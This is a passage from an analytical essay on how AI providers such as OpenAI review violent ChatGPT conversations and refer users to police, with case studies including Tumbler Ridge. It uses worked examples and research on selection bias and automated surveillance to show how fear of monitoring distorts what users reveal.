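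None of these cases perfectly isolates one factor, but people seem to care a great deal about what a reader can do to them. Pilots give NASA their names because it cannot suspend their certificates, and National Guard members disclosed less when their answers could reach military staff. Anonymity still matters, partly because a promise not to act against people who give their names may be broken. The British troops had such a promise, but those who gave their names were still less likely to report PTSD. A credible rule that contractors cannot report anyone whose chats they read may therefore reassure users more than removing usernames from those chats.

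Advance notice can silence people or encourage them to speak, depending on the rule. Men in Maryland stopped coming forward when the clinic told them it would report them, while pilots sent in reports after the FAA promised not to use them for punishment. A provider could keep users candid for a while by saying little about who reads their chats, but the FAA's history suggests that it may lose their trust later. Pilots who felt misled by the FAA's study of near-collisions distrusted its next programme, and the agency had to hand the work to NASA.

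## OpenAI's review of violent conversations and its referrals to police

OpenAI tells the police about some users who seem likely to hurt other people. It writes its own rules for doing this, unlike therapists, who are bound by the Tarasoff duty. The company explained the practice partway through *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a long post about people in distress. A small team reviewed the conversations of users who were planning to harm others, and OpenAI might inform the police if the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It did not report people who threatened only themselves, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

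OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gave a fuller account eight months later, after a mass shooting in Canada drew attention to these decisions.

### From a flag to a police report

Suppose the divorced man writes to ChatGPT that he will wait outside his former wife's office on Friday with a knife. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to help plan violence, so it should not advise him. Separate software checks what users write and how they behave for signs of danger, and it may flag the conversation.

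A trained reviewer then reads the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the man's earlier behaviour. OpenAI includes this step because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying what the user meant. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the man broke the company's rules, or pass the case on for closer review. If he had only written "I could kill her" after a custody hearing and then asked how to appeal against the decision, the reviewer might well dismiss the flag.

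If OpenAI decides that a user's offence warrants a ban, it aims to close the account immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. In most of these cases, OpenAI doesn't involve anyone else.

Staff investigate a few cases further, assessing the overall risk against structured criteria that OpenAI has not specified. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A serious breach of the rules is therefore enough for a ban, but OpenAI must judge what the user will do next before it makes a referral.

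The man with the knife has given OpenAI a target, a means and a time. Under the criteria in its April 2026 statement, OpenAI could refer him to police even without these details, for instance if he had spent weeks describing his former wife's movements and his rage at her. The wording also became firmer. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer a case that met its test, and in April 2026 it wrote that it does refer such cases.

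### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and staff reviewed it. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI closed the account that month.

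On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother, her brother and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia (The Express Tribune, 2026). She also injured about 25 people before killing herself, according to police cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack.

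The Canadian government summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. In a letter to the country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February, the company's vice-president of global policy confirmed the detection, the human review and the ban (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that the reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in the material available to them in June. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public.

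The second account shows how a ban can deprive an overseer of information. After OpenAI closed the first account, it could learn nothing more from it, and Van Rootselaar knew that the company objected to what she had written. With the second account, she could keep using ChatGPT without OpenAI connecting her to the earlier messages. O'Leary did not disclose what the second account contained, so it is unclear whether it would have revealed a more definite plan.

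O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on how sensitive the detection software should be. She also wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago" and would refer the June account to police under the new criteria. Outsiders cannot check the claim about the June account without seeing the messages and the criteria, and the company had an interest in showing it had fixed the problem.

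Global News asked OpenAI when it had changed the criteria and got no answer, according to its article *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If "several months" is accurate, the looser criteria were in force before the shooting, which took place 16 days before the letter. OpenAI could then have rechecked the accounts it had banned under the stricter test, but O'Leary did not mention any such search. According to The Logic, Solomon later asked the company to revisit a year of flagged messages and said that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him reassessments were already under way. Solomon also asked experts at the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new procedures.

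David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, believed that a referral could have prevented the deaths. It might have, but police would have needed grounds to act eight months before the attack, based on messages that OpenAI's staff disagreed about. Canadian privacy law did not require OpenAI to report the messages. Eby called for a national reporting threshold because he did not trust companies to set their own. He called Altman's April apology to the town necessary but "grossly insufficient" (The Next Web, 2026).

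### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is a little over two a day worldwide. OpenAI has more than 900 million users, so it referred about one in 4.5 million, assuming each referral concerned a different person.

The number of violence referrals is small compared with OpenAI's other dealings with authorities. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests. If requests continued at that rate over the summer, OpenAI volunteered one violence referral for every two requests it received. In the first half of the year, it also sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation, about 300 times as many per quarter as its violence referrals.

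*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to a particular person, or how many led to an arrest or a charge. The company also gave no figures for earlier quarters and no count of mistakes, such as referrals that police investigated and found harmless. If between a tenth and half of the referrals were mistakes, roughly 20 to 100 people came to the attention of the police without good cause in those three months.

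Without earlier figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 200 is a rise. Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, because more users may be planning violence or the software may have become better at finding them. The more flexible criteria would also raise the number even if users' behavior hadn't changed.

In the same announcement, OpenAI described ways to intervene without involving a person. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. All users will get less detail about past mass attacks, and teenagers will get less practical information about weapons. Parents with linked accounts already receive an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence.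 These measures could stop some people early, but OpenAI learns nothing further from a conversation once it has been ended.

### Half a conversation as evidence

OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports of two cases. One concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. According to Rijo, the authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police arrested him on 19 June 2026, a day before he allegedly planned to kill his son, according to Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho*.

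The man denies guilt through his lawyer. He spent 54 days in custody and was released in August on the condition that he wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. According to Rijo, the lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

Those replies could change the meaning of a message. "On Saturday" would be alarming if ChatGPT had asked when he meant to do it, and harmless if it had asked when he was taking the boy fishing. The replies might also show that he and ChatGPT were making up a story, or that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Or they might strengthen the case against him, for instance if he had brushed aside repeated appeals to get help. Experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) stressed the need to examine the full context of such conversations.

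The second case, in Florida, suggests that the Brazilian file was not unique. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a break-up and soon threatened to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, again without ChatGPT's replies, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today. The deputy who read them saw repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

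In Florida, though, the police had evidence beyond the chat. They visited the woman, who said he had been harassing her since the break-up and showed them threatening messages she had saved. He pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. Some of what he had told ChatGPT may have been false. He claimed to have bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, according to a report from South Korea (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

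OpenAI relies on reviewers who read the surrounding conversation to distinguish plans from fantasies. In these two cases, it seems to have given the police less context than its staff had. It may have left out ChatGPT's replies to disclose as little as possible, but they reveal no more of the victim's secrets, and a court can hardly judge the user's words without them. Omitting the replies also hides from investigators how the chatbot responded to a man who was threatening murder.

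### The promised safety report

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It is meant to explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and other dangers, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has not said which figures it will include. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or the number of conversations that ChatGPT ends.

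A useful report would count cases at every stage: how many conversations the software flagged, how many staff opened, how many users lost their accounts and how many cases OpenAI referred to the police. These counts would show how many people's private messages staff read for each referral. OpenAI would also need to ask the police what they found. The police will not always answer, and an investigation that ends without charges does not prove there was no danger. But even partial answers from a few countries would reveal more about mistakes than the total alone.

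### The case for telling the police

The Florida case is the best argument for referral. The woman was so afraid of her boyfriend's reaction that she broke up with him by phone. Afterwards he sent messages to her and also wrote to ChatGPT. When OpenAI passed on the ChatGPT conversations, the police learned of a threat that by then included her family. No one can know whether he would have attacked her, but the police had good reason to step in.

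On 3 December 2026, a coalition of US state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards against people using chatbots to plan gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

A weaker argument for referral is that it might also prevent violence by deterring people who expect OpenAI to notice their plans. Someone who fears a referral can stop telling ChatGPT about his plan, which is much easier than giving it up. He would lose the chatbot's help, but OpenAI already trains ChatGPT to refuse such help. His intended victim would be no safer, and OpenAI could no longer warn anyone.

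His silence could still do some good if talking to a chatbot encourages his plan. The Florida deputy's description of rehearsal makes this plausible. A man who cannot go over an attack with a responsive chatbot every night may lose interest in it, or he may go over it alone.

### The case against, and some replies

People write about violence when they are angry, working on a novel or frightened by the news. Because real plots are so rare among hundreds of millions of users, even accurate software will flag many harmless people. Human review removes some of these errors, and the experts may remove more. Under the flexible criteria, reviewers no longer need a target, a means and a time, so they will catch more dangerous people but also more who are merely furious. If police visit someone who was flagged by mistake, an appeal can restore the person's account but can't reverse the visit.

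Such a visit can be dangerous. Officers who have heard that a man may be about to kill someone arrive expecting violence, and he may be confused, suicidal or armed. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by not reporting people who threaten only themselves. But some people threaten both themselves and others. The Florida man had written that he would kill himself after the murder, and someone in his state may need a psychiatrist as much as a police officer.

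Police can reduce the risk by speaking to the possible victim first, as they did in Florida. She could help them recognize a false alarm before they visit the user. They can do this only if the messages identify her, which OpenAI's criteria no longer require. In April OpenAI also announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact for it to notify when they may need support. A sister or a friend might calm a distressed man better than an officer could, but notifying them would not warn a former girlfriend that he is outside.

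Referral may also silence people who are no danger to anyone. Unwanted thoughts of harming one's baby are common among new mothers and seldom lead to violence. A mother who has them may badly need to hear this, but she may not ask if she has read that OpenAI reports users to the police. At the Maryland clinic, men stopped coming forward once psychiatrists had to report them, which shows how strong this effect can be when people are sure of the consequences.

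Even if her chance of a police visit is tiny, users act on what they believe, and they can learn little from news reports about arrests about how OpenAI would treat a question like hers. The company could publish examples of messages it would never refer to police. These might reassure her, but they would also help a dangerous user phrase his plans more carefully.

Users who move to another large provider can still be reported to police. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, Anthropic reported a Florida woman who had told Claude about violent ideas, and she now faces a felony charge. As such cases become known, people who want to avoid a referral have more reason to run a model on their own computer, where no reviewer can misunderstand what they say or warn the person they threaten.

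### Whether users became more guarded

There is little direct evidence on how users reacted to OpenAI's reviews and referrals. OpenAI's posts of August 2025 and April 2026 contain no figures on it. In October the company did not even publish the number of accounts it had banned, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The studies of chatbot users show that some people leave things out because they fear the police, but they did not compare what users said before and after OpenAI described its referrals.

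The Florida case shows that publicity does not silence everyone. The man began writing to ChatGPT in March 2026, within weeks of worldwide reports that OpenAI had considered telling the police about Van Rootselaar. He may have missed the news, or been too distressed to care. His case cannot show how many others kept quiet, because people who stopped telling ChatGPT about violent thoughts would not appear among the referrals.

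OpenAI could look for a change in its own records, but news of the Tumbler Ridge account broke days after a mass shooting, when many people were probably asking ChatGPT about guns and killers anyway. Their questions could hide a drop in personal confessions, much as the Boston bombing complicates the Wikipedia figures. The announcement of 30 October 2026 offers a better test, provided that OpenAI uses the period before the new safeguards took effect. They were to arrive over the following weeks, and once ChatGPT starts ending violent conversations, their number and length will fall whatever users intend. Before the first of these changes, users could read about the referrals while ChatGPT still behaved as it had. If first-person accounts of violent thoughts fell during that period, without a similar fall in questions about crime novels or the news, that would suggest people had become more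 careful.

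## How withheld and missing conversations distort an overseer's figures

If OpenAI did find that people were writing less about their violent thoughts, it would still have to work out what the fall meant. The following worked example uses invented figures.

### A million users and a thousand dangerous ones

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 1,000 of whom intend to hurt someone. Sixty per cent of those 1,000 reveal their intention in a conversation, and the provider's software flags 90 per cent of those who do. The software also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the 999,000 harmless users, such as novelists and people venting anger.

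true flags = 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 540

false flags = 999,000 × 0.001 = 999

Reviewers open 1,539 conversations, and 35 per cent of them come from dangerous users. The software wrongly flags only one harmless user in a thousand, but most of its flags are false because harmless users outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1. If the base rate (the share of all users who are dangerous) were lower, with only 100 dangerous users, the same software would produce 54 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so 5 per cent of its flags would be correct. Real plots are probably rarer still, given that OpenAI referred about one user in 4.5 million to the police in three months.

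Now suppose users learn that staff read flagged conversations, and only 40 per cent of dangerous users still reveal their intention. True flags fall to 360. Harmless users write as before, so the 999 false flags remain, and the share of flags that are true drops to 26 per cent. The provider now misses 640 dangerous users instead of 460. Better software could not make up the loss, because even if it caught everything that dangerous users revealed, it would find 400 of them, fewer than the 540 it found before.

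Monitoring could also improve the figures. Suppose only harmless users become more careful, and false flags halve. Then 52 per cent of flags are correct, and reviewers open a third fewer conversations while still finding every dangerous user they would have found before. But some harmless users may be worse off, such as the new mother who is afraid to ask about her unwanted thoughts.

Both groups may well grow careful at once. If true flags fall to 360 and false ones to about 500, 42 per cent of flags are correct, up from 35 per cent at the start. The share rises whenever false flags fall by a larger proportion than true ones. A provider could therefore report that its flags had become more accurate while it was finding 180 fewer dangerous people.

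### One fall, several causes

A provider whose true flags fell from 540 to 360 could not tell from those totals whether it had deterred a third of the dangerous users or whether that third had moved to models on their own computers. Either change would leave 667 dangerous users on the service, and 667 × 0.6 × 0.9 is about 360.

| What happened | True flags | People who still intend harm | Of these, not flagged |
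|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 540 | 1,000 | 460 |
| Silence: 40% reveal their intention, not 60% | 360 | 1,000 | 640 |
| Deterrence: a third give up their plans | 360 | 667 | 307 |
| Displacement: a third go elsewhere | 360 | 1,000 | 640 |

More than twice as many dangerous people go undetected after silence or displacement as after deterrence. These effects can also combine. If 800 people still intended harm and half of them revealed it, the software would again flag 360.

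The number of true flags is the product of three quantities: how many people are dangerous, what share of them reveal it, and what share of those the software catches. The provider can estimate the third by running the software on test conversations. It can then estimate how many dangerous people reveal themselves, but not how many there are in total, however many conversations it examines.

In practice the provider would be worse off than this, because reviewers cannot always tell a true flag from a false one. Anyone can count the total number of flags, but it falls by only 12 per cent, from 1,539 to 1,359. A violent film or a news story could easily hide a change of that size.

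### When one group goes quieter than another

Suppose the million users fall into two equal groups, each with 500 dangerous people, and members of the first group distrust the police. Before the news, 60 per cent of the dangerous people in each group revealed their intention. Afterwards, 30 per cent did so in the first group and 54 per cent in the second.

first group: 500 × 0.30 × 0.9 = 135 true flags

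second group: 500 × 0.54 × 0.9 = 243 true flags

The second group now appears 1.8 times as dangerous as the first, although the two are equally dangerous. The provider might assign more reviewers to the second group, or train its next detection software mainly on that group's way of writing. The software would then get better at recognising threats from people who already speak openly, and might get worse at recognising them from everyone else.

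Criminologists face this problem with police records, which contain only the crimes that people report and officers record. Residents who see the police as just and legitimate are more willing to report crimes, according to research reviewed in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025). *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the example of Kensington, where racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes. White working-class residents did complain, but the police tended to reject their reports. A district can therefore look safe because its residents have stopped calling the police, and the predictions of a model trained on these records may reflect who reports crime as well as where it happens.

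If the provider knew how many people in each group kept quiet, it could correct the error. Dividing 135 by 0.30 × 0.9 recovers the 500 dangerous people in the first group. Otherwise, the provider could at most notice that two similar groups produce very different numbers of flags. Researchers have tried something like this with crime, comparing each area's reports with those of similar areas. But *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) warns that finding an unusual reporting pattern is not the same as estimating the missing crime.

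### Conversations missing from the published figures

Some conversations take place but never enter the data that analysts study. OpenAI publishes statistics on what people use ChatGPT for under the name Signals. The first release drew on 100,000 messages from each month between July 2024 and December 2025, 1.8 million in all. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the sample left out four kinds of material:

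- messages from users who had opted out of model training
- conversations that users had deleted
- messages from accounts that were banned or deactivated
- messages from users who gave their age as under 18

Each exclusion has good reasons behind it, but together they remove many of the conversations that matter most for safety. People probably delete the chats they would least like anyone to see. Leaving out banned accounts removes much of the worst misuse that OpenAI has detected, so Signals could not show how common misuse is. These gaps affect research more than enforcement, because OpenAI can still check conversations for abuse when users opt out of training.

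Suppose a tenth of users opt out and 6 per cent of their messages concern mental health, compared with 2 per cent for everyone else. If all users write equally often, the true share is 2.4 per cent, but the published figure would be 2.0 per cent. A quarter of all messages about mental health would be missing from the sample. OpenAI weights its sampled messages so that each day counts in proportion to its traffic. This corrects for uneven sampling over the month but does not account for the people who opted out.

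Users can also keep a single conversation out of the data. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) explains that temporary chats usually switch off both memory and training. Someone who normally lets OpenAI train on their conversations about recipes and work emails can therefore withhold one about an affair. Companies' conversations are missing because OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in, and Signals covers only consumer accounts.

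Outside researchers have built their own collections of conversations, partly because they cannot check what the companies publish. In Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Anka Reuel of Stanford University says of the companies' reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 people who agreed to share them. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 3.4 million conversations from an opt-in panel of Americans. Health is the most common subject in them, at one conversation in ten.

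The Rutgers figure draws on so many conversations that chance hardly affects it. But the panel is missing people who would not show a university their health questions, and recruiting more volunteers of the same kind won't fix that. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the people in a sample differ from those missing from it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) similarly criticizes public datasets for leaning towards casual use.

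### Who hands over their chats

A study of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters, shows how people who donate their chat logs can differ from other users. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) paid 1,131 American adults $4 each to complete a survey about their use of the service and their lives. They offered another $20 for chat logs, but only 237 people, or 21 per cent, shared them.

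Since everyone had filled in the survey, the researchers could compare donors with those who declined. The supplement to the 2026 journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, reports a regression that estimates how each trait changed the odds of donating with the others held constant. In the table below, a number above 1 means people with more of the trait were more likely to donate.

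| Trait | Odds of donating multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Being single | 1.49 |
| More willing to confide in chatbots | 1.46 |
| Longer use of Character.AI | 1.28 |
| Higher well-being | 0.83 |
| More intensive use of chatbots | 0.57 |

Except for the number for being single, each number refers to a one-unit difference on one of the study's scales. The units differ, so the sizes are not directly comparable. The supplement's text describes donors as more intensive users, but its table and caption show the opposite.

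Donors were thus more open with chatbots and less happy than other users with similar habits, so their logs may exaggerate how much the average user confides. But donors also chose which conversations to share and could black out passages first, so the most embarrassing material may be missing even from the logs of the most open people. Zhang and colleagues found emotional support in 80 per cent of the donated sessions and "risky and dark" role play in 31 per cent. No one knows whether the figures for all users would be higher or lower.

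In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 425 people who donated further records had used ChatGPT about as often as 342 who did not, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. But all 767 were established users whom the researchers had already selected, and people who chat equally often may talk about very different things. Donation bias also varies between services. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a comparison of four social media platforms that found different donation rates and different predictors of donation on each, so a correction worked out for Character.AI may not work for ChatGPT.

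### The Heckman correction

Researchers can adjust for traits they have measured, such as age, but adjusting for unmeasured traits is harder. For example, some people may not care who reads their chats, so they may donate them more readily and also confide more in them. Comparing donors and non-donors of the same age would not remove that difference.

Zhang and colleagues used a method named after the economist James Heckman, which estimates two equations together. One predicts who donates, and the other predicts the result of interest, which is available only for donors. In simplified form:

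a person donates if: score from measured traits + *u* > 0

result = prediction from measured traits + *e*

Here *u* stands for all the unmeasured reasons for donating, and *e* for all the unmeasured influences on the result. If indifference to privacy raises both, *u* and *e* rise together, and donors' results will be misleading. The correction adds a term to the second equation:

average result among donors = prediction from measured traits + *k* × λ

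λ = φ(score) / Φ(score)

Here φ is the height of the normal curve at the person's score, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that score, which equals the person's predicted chance of donating. λ is about 0.2 for someone with a 90 per cent chance, 0.8 for a 50 per cent chance and 1.8 for a 10 per cent chance. Someone who donated despite a 10 per cent chance probably had an unusually strong unmeasured reason. If such unlikely donors have higher results than their measured traits predict, the method treats the unmeasured reason as raising the result, estimates the strength of this link as *k* and allows for it.

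The correction works only if *u* and *e* follow the bell-shaped distribution that the formula assumes. To be convincing, it also needs a variable that affects whether people donate but has no direct effect on the result. The Character.AI study had no such variable. It predicted donation from age, gender, relationship status and length of use, all of which also appear in the equations for the results. The correction can therefore separate selection from the ordinary effects of these variables only through the exact curve of λ, and 237 people's logs are a small sample for that.

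The equation for donation also left out willingness to confide, intensity of use and well-being, although the supplement shows that all three predicted who donated. The method can account for omitted traits through *u*, but only if its assumptions hold. The study's main finding doesn't depend on any of this, because people who used the chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being in the full survey of 1,131 people as well as in the donated logs.

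A future study could meet the missing condition by randomly offering each person either $10 or $40 for their logs. More people would donate for $40, but the offer could not change what they had typed the year before.

Even a perfect Heckman correction would deal only with conversations that exist, not with those that users decided against having.

### How to tell deterrence from silence

A provider that wants to know why its number of flags has fallen needs information that does not depend on what users choose to type. It can start by showing a notice about human review to a random half of its users. In the invented example, the half without the notice would produce 270 true flags and the half with it 180. Random assignment would rule out the season or the news as the cause. The provider still would not know whether the missing 90 people had given up their plans or stopped writing about them,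 so it would need a second measurement in both halves.

To test whether a notice changes what people say, researchers have to show it before the conversation. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, built a chatbot that answered questions about Swiss ballot initiatives, then asked 205 people to donate their anonymised conversations to an open-source AI project. They randomly varied whether people saw a label explaining how the project would use the data and whether people could set limits on that use. Neither had a detectable effect on donation, and 91.7 per cent donated. But only about 17 people refused, too few to compare the four groups. People also saw the label or settings only after they had finished typing, so the experiment could not show whether either would have changed what they asked. Those who could set limits did use them, so agreeing to donate did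 not mean agreeing to every use of the data.

For the second measurement, an outside body could survey both halves anonymously, much as Warner did with the soldiers. If the same number of people in each half admitted they intended to hurt someone, the notice had silenced people. If fewer admitted it in the half with the notice, the notice might have deterred them. But people who had just read about human review might also distrust the survey and stay silent, which would look like deterrence.

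Rare intentions are also very hard to survey. Even if everyone told the truth, a survey would need about 117,000 respondents in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 1,000 dangerous people per million to 667. Heavy drinking is common enough to survey with a manageable sample. If a tenth of users drank heavily and a third of them stopped, about 1,100 respondents in each half would be enough.

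The survey and the chat logs could disagree even if no one was hiding anything. Voss (2026), in *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks*, reports research by Bick and colleagues on how people use AI at work, in which survey answers and chat logs barely agreed, with correlations as low as 0.10. The logs showed no use for a category of management work that covers 43 per cent of workers, which is more likely due to misclassification than secrecy. The provider should therefore check whether the gap is wider among users who saw the notice than among those who did not, since faulty categories would affect both groups equally.

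People who distrust even an anonymous survey may answer a list experiment. Researchers give half the respondents four harmless statements, such as "I have asked a chatbot for a recipe", and ask only how many are true. The other half get the same four statements plus a fifth, "I have kept something from a chatbot because a person might read it." If the first group averages 2.10 true statements and the second 2.22, about 12 per cent of people have held something back, but no single answer reveals who they are.

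The method doesn't protect someone for whom all five statements are true, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one applies, so the harmless ones should rarely all apply to one person. The harmless statements also add a lot of random variation to the answers. If answers typically differ by about one statement, 2,000 people in each half give a margin of error of about six percentage points. That might be good enough for measuring silence in general, but it is far too wide for measuring violent intentions. Even if all million users took part, the margin would still be 0.4 points, four times the 0.1 per cent that researchers were looking for.

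Records of actual harm don't depend on what users tell a chatbot, because victims can report attacks. Suppose that one in twenty of the 1,000 dangerous users would attack someone within a year. If the notice only made these users hide their plans, there would still be about 50 attacks, or more if the provider could no longer warn anyone. If it deterred some of them instead, there would be about 33. But somebody would have to link chatbot accounts to police files to count attacks separately for users who did and did not see the notice, and users who learned of that would have a new reason to keep quiet.

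A provider could avoid the linking by introducing the notice in some regions before others and comparing their crime figures, as Edwards did with the states that imposed a duty on therapists. But a region with a million users might record 4,000 serious assaults a year, and chance alone could move that total by more than 100 in either direction, so a drop of seventeen would be impossible to detect. The comparison would work better for fraud, if chatbots play a part in a large share of it, because victims and banks record their losses and there are far more cases to count.

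## Review by software with no human reader

If users keep quiet because a stranger might read their words, a provider could switch to automated-only review, where software examines conversations and acts on them without any person reading them. Spam filters have long worked this way, moving junk messages out of the inbox while nobody at the email company looks at them.

OpenAI also uses software to screen for violent conversations, but staff then read the ones it selects. A review is automated-only if no person, inside or outside the company, reads what the software flags. A program that forwarded threats straight to the police would not qualify, because an officer would read them.

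### Whether a machine can invade privacy

In December 2005 the American judge Richard Posner defended domestic surveillance in *The Washington Post*, writing that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". TeachPrivacy, a privacy blog, criticised the passage the same day. Posner reasoned that a computer is not sentient, and that its initial search for names, addresses and phone numbers keeps most of the data from reaching an intelligence officer. According to *Computer Processing and the Law* (2009), an American appeals court took a similar view in *Warshak v. United States*; it saw no invasion of privacy when a computer scans millions of emails for pornography or viruses.

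Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself* (2005) objected that officials tend to put everyone under surveillance simply because they can. Daily Kos, a political blog, said that without oversight, citizens could not be sure that only machines were picking people out.

In *Surveillance by Algorithm* (2014), the security expert Bruce Schneier disputed a Google executive's defense of Gmail scanning, which compared the computer to a dog that sees its owner naked. Schneier wrote that a dog cannot remember the details or tell anyone, and a court order cannot extract them. A computer may store what it scans, and then thieves can steal the data, the company can use it and the authorities can demand it. The computer also makes decisions about people, and its mistakes do more harm when they affect a credit rating than when they affect which advertisement someone sees. Schneier considers scanning to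 be surveillance if people could look at the data, even if no one does.

Schneier concedes that nobody would need to worry about a computer as isolated as a dog. He and Posner therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone can isolate a computer from the people who run it.

Suppose software checks the divorced man's question about wine, finds nothing dangerous and discards the result. Posner's argument works well here, since nobody learns about the wine and nothing happens to the man. The provider still stores the chat so that he can return to it. A thief or a court could obtain that copy, but they could do so even if no software had scanned it. He also has to trust that the provider discarded the result.

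Suppose a novelist asks for help with a scene in which a stalker waits outside an office, and the software misclassifies the scene as a real plan and closes her account. No one has read her draft, so by Posner's standard she has kept her privacy, though she may have lost months of work. One could call this unfair treatment rather than an invasion of privacy, but either way she will probably be more careful about what she types next time.

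If the software sends the novelist's scene to the police, an officer reads it and Posner's argument no longer covers her. In his own example, too, computers sifted the data so that intelligence officers could read what remained. His argument applies to people the computer passes over, but not to those it flags by mistake. There would also be no reviewer at the company to recognise the scene as fiction before the police saw it.

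### Whether people mind software less

Lucas's participants were less afraid when they thought a computer was interviewing them, which suggests that users would welcome review by software alone. But that computer did not judge them or decide anything about them. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments on how people react to software that judges them or makes decisions about them.

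In the first experiment, 107 Americans recalled one time when AI monitored and evaluated them and one time when a person did. In the second, 157 students brainstormed ideas for a theme park in groups on Zoom, believing that either an AI or a research assistant was watching. After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then worked alone. The third experiment repeated this with 117 people, but both watchers appeared only as a name on the screen and sent the message in writing. In the fourth, 814 people imagined working in a call centre that analysed some of their calls, either to evaluate them or to give them feedback for their own development.

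In the table, the figure for an algorithm comes first and the figure for a person second. Higher autonomy scores mean that people felt freer.

| Experiment | Autonomy (out of 7) | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered surveillance | 2.81 / 3.32 | Wish to resist: 3.54 / 2.93 out of 7 |
| Theme park | Not measured | Criticised the surveillance: 30.9% / 6.6%. Ideas: 6.1 / 8.4 |
| Theme park, repeated | 3.91 / 4.61 | Criticised the surveillance: 11.7% / 0%. Ideas: 6.2 / 7.7 |
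| Call centre, evaluation | 2.49 / 2.85 | Intention to quit: 5.20 / 4.92 out of 7 |
| Call centre, feedback | 3.18 / 3.03 | Intention to quit: 4.34 / 4.55 out of 7 |

All the differences in the first three experiments were statistically significant. In the call centre, only the difference in autonomy under evaluation was.

Schlund and Zitek suggest that people expect software to miss the context of what they do, so they feel they must act in ways it cannot misread. They quote a student who tried to become "like a mannequin" during exams monitored by software. But lost autonomy did not explain why people had fewer ideas, so the supposed AI may just have distracted them. Schlund and Zitek's earlier conference abstract, *I'll be Watching You* (2021), reports that people also felt AI invaded their privacy more than human managers did, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Posner's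 argument.

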